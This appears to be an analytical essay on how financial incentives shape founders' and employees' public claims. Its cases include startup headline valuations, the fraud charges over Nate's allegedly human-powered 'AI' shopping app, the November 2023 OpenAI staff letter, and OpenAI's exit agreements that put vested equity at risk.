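If another company bought Square, the Series E investors would receive at least $15.46 a share before anyone else got anything. If Square went public, they would receive at least $18.56 of stock for each share. After allowing for these terms, the model valued a common share at $5.62 and the whole company at $2.2 billion. The headline price overstated the value of a common share by 175 percent.

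Square listed 13 months later at $9 a share, above the model's estimate but far below $15.46. The Series E investors received an extra $93 million of stock to make up their guaranteed amount, which diluted the other shareholders. Around the time of the funding round, Square had granted many options with an exercise price of $9.11. Employees who compared that with $15.46 would have expected a gain of more than $6 a share, but at the listing price they would have gained nothing by exercising the options.

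Square was an extreme case. In a later version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) found that headline prices overstated the value of common shares by an average of 56 percent at 135 US companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. At that rate, a common share with a headline price of $1 is worth about 64 cents. Nearly half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion on this measure. The estimates depend on how risky startups are assumed to be, but large changes to that assumption made little difference in the 2017 paper's standard example. Calculating a founder's price incentive from a headline valuation will therefore usually overstate it.

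A company can even raise its headline valuation while losing value. In August 2008, after a third failed test flight, SpaceX sold new shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 in the previous round. It also promised the buyers twice their money back if another company bought SpaceX. The headline valuation rose by 36 percent, while the model's estimate of the company's value fell by 67 percent. Gornall and Strebulaev do not accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since the terms may only reflect how hard it was to raise money during the financial crisis. But a founder can mislead people by quoting such a valuation, even if the figure is accurate.

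### The case against Albert Saniger

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC brought parallel cases against Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate. The startup promised that its shopping app could complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. The authorities say Saniger lied to investors about how the app did this. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the authorities' account of what Nate's technology could do and what he knew has not been proven in court.

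According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger began looking for investors in spring 2019. A pitch document described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention". In February 2020, an employee of one venture fund asked how often a human had to intervene. Saniger replied that automation succeeded in 93 to 97 percent of cases, excluding problems such as declined cards and assuming that users were typical of people worldwide. He said the figure was above 99 percent for Nate's target customers and the websites they used most.

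The SEC alleges that people, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. This fund and another each invested $4 million within five weeks of that reply.

Saniger raised more money in the first half of 2021. The new pitch document claimed that Nate's neural networks could read web pages and shop on them as a customer would. On 11 June, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The round closed that month at about $34 million, including another $5.4 million from the fund that had asked about human involvement. Also in June, Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the round's investors.

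Investors could try the app themselves, and the SEC alleges that Saniger prepared for this by having engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. The SEC also alleges that the engineers had a list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later.

Most of Nate's staff did not know the automation rate either, according to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025). It alleges that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard displaying the rate and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. CBS News reported that, according to the indictment, Nate opened a second call centre in Romania after a storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, and that Saniger had workers put investors' orders first.

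According to prosecutors, Saniger tried to build the technology by buying AI from another company and hiring data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, Nate began using bots for some orders. These were simpler programs that worked only on websites they had been trained on. In his first pitch document, Saniger had criticised bots for crashing whenever a shop changed its site.

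In June 2022, the technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's claims about AI. Nate could not complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

The $3 million share sale is the clearest sign that Saniger gained personally from the alleged deception. It does not show why he made the claims, which allegedly began about two years earlier. The SEC does not give the size of his stake, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction he sold. If he sold a twentieth of it, he would have kept $57 million on paper and lost all of it when Nate collapsed.

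Prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC wants the court to make him repay his gains and pay penalties, and to bar him from running a listed company. In June 2026, *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as in their early stages. Saniger, who lives in Spain, had waived extradition and was free on a $250,000 bond. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, with a status conference on 5 November. The SEC's case was moving more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain.

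Quinn Emanuel considers the Nate prosecution the first case about a company's AI claims to investors to head for trial rather than settle. Companies that settle with the SEC usually neither admit nor deny its findings, so the earlier cases did little to establish how much a founder can exaggerate a claim about AI before it becomes fraud.

### Who can check a private founder's claims

An early investor in Nate took the sensible precautions of trying the app and asking how often humans stepped in. If the allegations are true, neither helped, because Saniger controlled both how the app performed in the trial and what the investor was told.

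At a listed company, analysts or short sellers might have challenged the claims. Listed companies must publish regular accounts, which analysts compare with what executives have said. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and profit if they can buy them back for less, so they have a financial reason to look for false claims. A post on a Columbia Law School blog describes how their findings can force companies to correct the record. Some short sellers spread false claims themselves. Short selling is rarely practical at a startup whose shares seldom trade.

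Without these checks, Pollman argues, hype in the media can have a disproportionate effect. A founder also has to convince only some investors to complete a funding round. Many venture capitalists declined to invest in the blood-testing company Theranos when its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, would not give them details of the technology. Holmes raised more than $700 million from others, and a jury later convicted her of defrauding investors. Popular startups can also refuse to share information. Investors in one of Uber's late rounds reportedly received no financial information beyond a list of risks.

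A startup's board is also often a weak check. Pollman, drawing on her earlier work, writes that founders and venture capitalists dominate most boards, and that independent directors typically hold at most a quarter of the seats. Some founders also have shares with extra votes. Venture funds want to know the truth about their investments, but many also value their holdings at the price of the latest round, so exposing a false claim would make their results look worse. Pollman warns that investors who discover fraud may prefer to conceal it.

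Employees might notice a false claim, but many know little about the company's finances. Under SEC Rule 701, most private companies need only give staff a copy of the equity plan. Companies that grant more than $10 million of equity under the rule in a year must also provide financial statements and a list of risks. Pollman cites legal scholars, including Yifat Aran, who consider these disclosures inadequate and badly suited to employees' needs.

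Founders also have a reason to mislead their staff, who often accept lower salaries in exchange for equity. At the software company Good Technology, executives told employees not to worry while the company was lowering its forecasts in documents for investors. BlackBerry then bought the company at a price that left the employees' options with little of their former value. Some employees had already exercised their options and paid tax on shares valued at ten times what they turned out to be worth.

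Anti-fraud law also covers private companies. SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. But most cases under the rule have concerned listed companies, and enforcement can be slow. The authorities charged Saniger about six years after the first alleged false statements and more than two years after Nate had closed. In a 2021 summary of her article, Pollman recommended more public enforcement, better information for startup employees, and a stronger role for gatekeepers in monitoring companies.

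Founders also have a reputation to protect, because they need to raise money again and venture capitalists talk to each other. Reputation matters less to a founder who expects the company to fail without the next round, and less when the money comes from mutual funds or sovereign wealth funds, which are newer to startups and less connected to venture capitalists. At Nate, a news report did the most visible damage to the founder's credibility, almost three years before the charges.

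### Do private founders exaggerate more?

Founders of private companies have more room to exaggerate than executives of listed companies, but that does not prove they exaggerate more often. Pollman acknowledges that nobody can know how common fraud is at private companies.

Famous prosecutions usually follow a company's collapse, so they are a poor guide to how often founders make false claims to investors. If a founder falsely claims that a product works, raises money and gets it working six months later, investors have lost nothing and may never find out.

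The number of known cases depends on how often people lie and how often they are caught. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 private founders and 100 of 1,000 chief executives of listed companies make a seriously false claim. If one in ten of the founders' false claims and four in ten of the executives' are discovered, the public will hear about 10 founders and 40 executives, and the founders will appear four times as honest. Founders could instead appear less honest than they are relative to executives, because startups fail more often than listed companies and failure tends to expose lies.

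Some evidence does not rely on prosecutions. Pollman quotes a consultant who investigates startups for investors and estimates that three-quarters of the 150 early-stage companies he examined had given investors misleading or deliberately incomplete information. But the estimate comes from one person, "incomplete" information includes much that is not fraud, and he had no similar group of listed companies to compare them with.

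Gornall and Strebulaev's sample is more useful because they did not choose companies for suspected misconduct. By August 2017, 44 of the companies had listed, been taken over or closed. The last headline valuation had overstated a company's worth by an average of 79 percent in the fifth that did worst relative to that valuation, and by 43 percent in the fifth that did best. Struggling companies may have offered new investors unusually generous terms to keep the headline figure up, or because they needed the money and had no better offer. They could have offered such terms without lying to anyone.

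A listing does not stop executives from making false claims. The SEC alleged that Kubient, an advertising technology company, had no data to support claims in its listing documents about how well its AI detected fraud. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, which prosecutors described as an accounting fraud, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The vesting-month research also found little sign that analysts discouraged executives from timing news to suit their share sales.

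The claim that private founders exaggerate more is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would need to compare a random sample of fundraising pitches with the companies' internal records, and do the same for a similar sample from listed companies. Startups and their investors hold most of the private records and have little reason to share them.

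## OpenAI's staff letter and the pending share sale, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, while staff were waiting to sell some of their equity at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. By Monday night, almost all staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate him. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a private company's employees might gain financially from a public statement, but in this case they know the price and rough date of the planned sale, and several of the people involved have since testified under oath.

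### A sale in its final weeks

The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the tender offer. The Information reported that Thrive and other investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and existing investors. Divided equally among OpenAI's 770 or so employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The real amounts would have varied widely because long-serving staff usually hold far more stock than recent hires, and some of the money would have gone to the investors who sold.

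The share sale's prospects depended on whether Altman seemed likely to return. On Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected the sale to fail or the price to drop. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday morning, after Microsoft had announced that it was hiring him, Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman at OpenAI. The sale was back on track, still at an $86 billion valuation, as soon as he was reinstated. Any employee who followed the news could see that they were more likely to be able to sell their shares at that valuation if Altman returned.

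Much of this reporting came from anonymous sources, and investors who wanted Altman back had a reason to make the sale sound conditional on his return. Some investors were also considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* said this "seemed designed to pressure the board".

### From the dismissal to the letter

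The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI unit at the company.

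In a letter published on Monday, staff called on every director to resign and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". More than 500 people had signed before 9 a.m. in San Francisco. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Microsoft had prepared to take on OpenAI's staff en masse. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that its lawyers had a new subsidiary ready within 24 hours and that bringing over Altman and the team could cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. That was more than a quarter of OpenAI's valuation at the time. If much of it was meant to replace equity, staff had far more at stake than the $1 billion in shares that they and others could sell in the tender offer.

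### What staff and investors said about money

Business Insider interviewed current and former employees a few weeks later. According to summaries by other outlets, money was a significant factor. Best of AI reported that staff had millions of dollars in equity at stake and doubted that Microsoft would match it, although the company had verbally agreed to match their pay. Wccftech reported that a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) mentions both staff's fear of financial loss and their dislike of what they saw as Microsoft's bureaucracy.

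These accounts are direct evidence that money mattered to some signatories, but they come from only a handful of people and cannot show how many of the other 700 or so felt the same way.

Staff would have lost money by carrying out their threat to leave, because they would have given up their unvested equity. They might also have put their vested equity at risk under exit agreements that became public only in 2024. Employees who cared only about money would therefore have wanted to make the threat but not act on it, which fits the claim that they were bluffing.

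The price incentive better explains why staff would want the letter to succeed than why any one of them signed it. Suppose an employee has $2 million of equity that will be worthless unless Altman returns, and the letter raises the chance of his return from 40 to 80 percent. The letter is worth $800,000 to that employee, but if all 747 signatures contributed equally, the employee's own is worth only about $1,100. Signing also carried little risk, since Microsoft was offering jobs to everyone and Salesforce had promised to match the pay of any researcher who resigned.

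Investors were more open about their interests. Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global wanted to protect their investment, according to people familiar with the matter cited by South China Morning Post. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, publicly urged the remaining directors to "forgive, forget and move on", in a post reproduced by Fortune (2023). Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff letter. If so, people whose job was to protect an investment helped write the letter, although that does not explain why employees signed it.

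### Why Ilya Sutskever changed sides

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who removed Altman. On Monday he signed the letter demanding that all board members resign, himself included, and wrote online, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

Ilya Sutskever gave sworn evidence in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit purpose. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his questioning in October 2025, covers Altman's dismissal and Sutskever's finances. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought dismissal was the right response.

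Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried, on the Saturday after the dismissal, about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he replied. His own lawyer told him not to say what the equity was worth. But at the trial in May 2026, he said it had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and was now worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

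Neither figure measures what Sutskever stood to lose in 2023. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* valued OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion, which would make his stake about 0.8 percent. At the $86 billion valuation, the same percentage would be worth roughly $700 million. His actual stake in 2023 could have been worth well above or below that, because OpenAI has since restructured and issued new equity, and Sutskever testified that his stake had grown after he left in 2024.

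CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes his explanation in court for the reversal: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." He had a stake worth billions of dollars in the company being sued, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's team asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. She refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him. His testimony did not entirely favour OpenAI, since he stood by his criticism of Altman.

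His stake alone cannot explain the change, because he held the same equity when he voted to dismiss Altman on Friday. He knew less then about how staff would react. He had expected them not to feel strongly either way, and he testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire them. Once he learned that almost everyone might leave, he had reason to fear for both his life's work and his fortune.

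The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent and had no equity in OpenAI. They agreed to reinstate Altman a day after Sutskever changed sides, so a director could evidently give way without having any shares to protect. With only four people to compare, the extra day they held out could have many causes.

Murati's position was similar to Sutskever's, in that she signed the letter despite her own complaints about Altman. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said in video testimony for the trial that Altman had undermined her and had not always been truthful with her.

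### Other reasons to sign

Apart from money, there are at least four plausible reasons why so many people signed. The table lists what one would expect to see if each had been the main reason.

| Main reason | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People with more equity sign sooner and in greater proportion | No public record links signatures to holdings |
| Loyalty to Altman | His critics inside OpenAI refuse to sign | Murati and Sutskever signed |
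| Distrust of an unexplained decision | Support for the board recovers once it explains itself | The board gave no detailed reasons that week |
| Peer pressure | Some people sign against their own judgement | Some said later that they had felt pressure |
| Fear of collapse | People without equity also want Altman back | The directors without equity gave in |

Loyalty clearly motivated some people. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft announced any jobs, even though leaving could have cost them a lot of equity. They may also have been angry at how the board treated Altman and Brockman, and that anger is hard to separate from loyalty. Many employees then posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several with heart emojis.

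Staff had good grounds for distrusting the decision. According to PYMNTS, they complained in the letter that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations. Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, promised to investigate how it had dismissed Altman. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons, and Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. But Sutskever and Murati knew the allegations better than almost anyone, so they are unlikely to have signed because of a lack of explanation.

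Peer pressure is harder to measure. The number of signatures grew quickly on Monday, but perhaps only because people woke up and read the letter. By evening, only 23 employees had not signed. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was defending her own decision, but her claim fits the later accounts of pressure to sign.

Recent hires provide a partial test of the share sale's importance. OpenAI still had a twelve-month vesting cliff, so someone who joined in early 2023 had no vested equity and probably nothing to sell in December. At most 23 employees, whether recent hires or not, declined to sign, so the share sale alone probably cannot explain the nearly unanimous support. However, recent hires did hold unvested equity, which would have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed.

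The price incentive and the fear of collapse are almost impossible to separate, because employees who wanted to save the company for its mission and those who wanted to save it for the money both had reason to sign. So few people refused that even a full list of signatures and holdings would allow little comparison between them and the signers. The order in which people signed might be more revealing, if anyone kept a record of it. On the public evidence, money was one reason among several, and nobody can say how many people would not have signed without it.

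### The power to dismiss and the power to leave

OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that the company's mission would come before investors' profits. The board had six members, so removing Altman took four votes. The three independent directors could not remove him without Sutskever, who, unlike them, held equity. Sutskever testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors had left.

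Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the three independent directors held three of the four remaining seats, so they kept their majority when Sutskever changed sides. Staff and investors could not outvote them, but staff could quit and investors could decline to invest.

Directors with no equity could in principle accept the company's destruction, because they would lose no money. Sutskever said in his deposition that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

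Microsoft's offer weakened that position. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, California Insider reported. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could presumably continue much the same work with no nonprofit board above them. The directors would have lost their oversight without necessarily making the technology safer. The threat to leave could therefore influence directors who had no financial stake in the outcome.

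Over the weekend, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended quickly. He opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

Microsoft wanted the existing board to resign and OpenAI's governance to change to prevent a repeat. D'Angelo kept his seat when Altman returned, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. According to WIRED, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two. He described this input as suggestions. One of the people they discussed later joined the board, so OpenAI's largest investor had at least some say in who would oversee Altman.

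## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

If OpenAI employees had carried out their November 2023 threat to leave, they would have received exit papers that put their vested equity at risk unless they promised never to criticise the company. The public learned of these papers on 17 May 2024 from *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, in which the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described an agreement she had seen. Five days later, Piper published key documents in a second Vox article and named the executives who had signed them.

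At the time, staff held profit participation units (PPUs), which the exit papers called "units". Equity often made up most of what an employee expected to earn at OpenAI. Staff tended to assume that the company could not take back vested units, just as it could not reclaim salary it had already paid.

### How the papers worked together

In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", referring to their vested equity. A release is a promise not to sue over past events. Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for one, but employees who signed OpenAI's release only kept equity they had already earned.

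The agreement they had to sign also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and a confidentiality clause that made it a breach even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. An employee who signed and later broke either clause could lose the whole $2 million, just like one who had refused to sign.

Some departing employees had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit agreements expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a contract that lasts for life. One employee asked for another week to study the documents, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within the original seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

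OpenAI's power over vested equity came from the incorporation documents of the holding company for staff equity. Under these documents, departing employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and it had the same discretion over who could sell units in a tender offer.

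One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and sent new papers, under which anyone who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers. Tender offers were the only realistic way to turn units into cash, because OpenAI had no plans to list at the time and was too expensive for almost any buyer to acquire.

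The employee with $2 million would still own the units after such a ban. But if the employee saw only a 50% chance of ever selling them another way, the ban would cost the employee about $1 million in expectation. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

Former employees who signed still depended on OpenAI's discretion. To sell in a tender offer, they had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). They also worried about the company's right to buy them out at fair market value. For every grant, they had sent the IRS a form listing the units' fair market value as $0, and some asked whether OpenAI could use that figure to take the units for nothing. The form may have been routine, because a claim only on future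 profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes on the day it is granted. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's terms were, partly because they were discussing different powers over equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally have wide discretion over the resale and repurchase of their equity. By that account, OpenAI's control over who could sell was less unusual than its use of vested equity to obtain a promise of silence.

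### What Altman and Kwon said they knew

The day after the first article, Sam Altman apologised in a post online. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the exit documents should not have contained a provision about cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for how long it had stayed in the documents.

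Vox's documents carried these signatures:

| Document | Relevant terms | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and confidentiality, in exchange for units already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Holding company's incorporation documents, 10 April 2023 | Power to cancel vested units and to exclude holders from tender offers | Sam Altman |

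Altman's account could be true, since chief executives sign long legal documents drafted by their lawyers, and many do not read every clause. But these clauses gave OpenAI power over most of what its staff had earned, and he had signed them only 13 months earlier. His apology mentioned only the exit documents, although the incorporation documents also gave the company the power to cancel equity. Vox asked OpenAI whether his statements contradicted the documents he had signed, and the company did not answer.

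Kwon's account is harder to reconcile with the documents. The 60-day condition was written plainly in a letter with his signature on it, and OpenAI's representatives were pressing departing employees to sign in spring 2024. Perhaps staff added his signature to a standard letter. He may also have meant that the team had only recently recognised the provision as a problem, even if they had known about it for years.

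Neither executive explained who had decided to threaten the former employee with exclusion from tender offers. Somebody at OpenAI must have approved the new wording, which appeared only after the former employee had sought legal advice, so it is hard to see the threat as an old clause that everyone had forgotten. However, the documents do not show what Altman personally knew about it.

### Why an unused threat can silence people

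OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled vested units, and no former employee is known to have proved otherwise. Piper's sources told her that, as they understood it, the promise not to cancel them was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The number of cancellations is a poor measure of how well the threat worked. If all 100 departing employees sign and keep quiet, the company never needs to cancel any equity, and its record looks the same as that of a company with no such clause. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure.

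By the earlier formula, an employee with $2 million of units who sees a 5 percent chance of losing them over a single critical post faces an expected loss of $100,000, and usually gains nothing financially from writing it. OpenAI's messages made the chance seem higher, because its representative had told one departing employee that the effect on equity was "true for everyone".

The secrecy clause kept the perceived chance of losing equity high. Departing employees would have been reassured to learn that someone else had refused to sign and kept their units, but people who had signed could not discuss the agreement. OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, but that could do little to calm employees until the company publicised it in response to the Vox articles.

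Because the agreements were secret, someone who read a former employee's friendly remarks about OpenAI in 2023 did not know that the speaker might lose a fortune in vested equity for criticizing the company. They also could not conclude anything from a former employee's silence.

### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally more capable than people). He confirmed publicly that by not signing he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

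Kokotajlo believed he had given up his equity, so the perceived chance of loss in the formula was close to 100 percent and his expected loss was close to the equity's full value. For the example employee with $2 million, refusing to sign would cost $2 million, or 20 times the expected loss from one critical post after signing. Someone who cared only about money and still wanted to criticise OpenAI would have signed and then taken the risk. Refusing makes sense for a person who does not want to make a promise they expect to break, or who wants to speak often and without fear of a lawsuit.

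Two colleagues with identical grants may respond very differently to the same clause if their other wealth differs. Units worth $2 million are a sixth of the total wealth of a household with $10 million in other assets, but 80 percent for a household with $500,000 in other assets.

OpenAI later told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. If so, Kokotajlo kept his equity and lost far less than he had been willing to lose when he refused to sign.

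His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. It tells us little about what other former employees thought, because when speaking out costs this much money, the public hears mainly from the few who care least about the money or feel most strongly about the issue. Those few may hold stronger views than the colleagues who signed.

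### What departing leaders said in public

Two of OpenAI's most prominent researchers resigned in the same week in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to remove Altman and then changed sides, wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Jan Leike, who led a team with Sutskever that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, at first wrote only "I resigned."

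Leike became much more open on 17 May, six days before OpenAI released former staff from their promises, when he wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The exit terms clearly did not silence everyone. Someone who had just resigned might not have signed anything yet, and could still speak freely if they were willing to risk their equity.

Sutskever's farewell message is harder to interpret. He may have believed it, or wanted to leave on good terms. His large stake in the company also gave him an incentive to support its share price by sounding confident, whatever the exit papers required. He stood by his earlier criticism of Altman at the 2026 trial, but he was then answering questions under oath, which is very different from writing a farewell post. He could also have doubted Altman's honesty and still been confident in OpenAI's research.

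Criticism continued after the release. An employee who resigned in early June wrote in an internal Slack channel that leadership's responses had "completely broken" their trust. The employee asked Altman how he expected people to trust him to develop AGI safely when OpenAI had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff. Goldman (2025) reported that nine former employees and more than 20 other people signed a letter in April 2025 urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's planned restructuring. Under the old exit agreement, a former employee could have lost their vested units for signing it.

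The timing suggests at most that the release removed one obstacle to speaking out. Leike and Kokotajlo had spoken out before it, and by 2025 more people had left OpenAI and the restructuring had given them something specific to oppose.

### The release from non-disparagement

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI sent each former employee a memo. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", even for people who had not signed the exit agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove such clauses from its standard exit paperwork. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

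The release did not cover people whose non-disparagement promise was "mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. A company is more likely to make such a promise to a senior person who can negotiate exit terms than to a junior engineer who receives standard papers. If that happened at OpenAI, some of the people who knew most about its decisions were still barred from criticising the company.

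The memo also left unclear who could sell. In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances. He wrote that he and others needed answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity". OpenAI told CNBC in June that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. That left open who counted as eligible, how much they could sell and when.

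In its earlier tender offers, OpenAI had treated former employees differently from current staff. Former employees usually sold months later and, in at least two offers, had a limit only a fifth as high. Those who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official offer and had to sell separately, to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved.

OpenAI had a plausible reason for the rule on competitors. It told staff that the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer certain information, and that it had previously disclosed detailed finances and unannounced deals with Microsoft. A company would not want a rival's employees to read that. But the rule penalised people for where they chose to work, and OpenAI soon dropped it.

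In a policy document shared with staff in mid-June, OpenAI promised current and former employees the same sales limit and let people at competitors take part in its official stock sales. It also gave up forced buyouts at fair market value, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). That December, Fortune noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all used to work at OpenAI, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still had.

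Current staff kept two advantages. They would sell first if holders offered more shares than buyers wanted. OpenAI had also run "donation rounds", which let employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. It had told staff that future rounds would probably be for current employees only, and the June document did not cover donation rounds. Neither advantage depends on what a former employee says, so both give OpenAI less power to silence people than the old threat of exclusion did.

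Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell shares before a company goes public, thought that treating departing employees as opponents was also bad for business. Current employees expect to leave one day and notice how the company treats those who already have. OpenAI's quick retreat fits his view. It changed its exit terms within a week of the first Vox article and its tender rules within about a month, while it was competing hard for researchers. But the provision had been in place for about five years by then, so concern for morale had no visible effect until a journalist published the documents.

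### The "right to warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and for protection for people who go public after other routes have failed.

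Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The May release had freed former staff to criticise the company, but current employees could still lose their jobs and with them their unvested equity.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little the group alleged in public. Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. His one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories said their agreements prevented them from saying more.

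This explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had given up enforcing promises not to criticise the company, which are separate from promises to keep information confidential. A former employee could now call the company reckless but might still be unable to describe the internal test or email that led them to think so. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, however, because a group with serious evidence that it may not reveal would make the same general accusations as a group with no such evidence.

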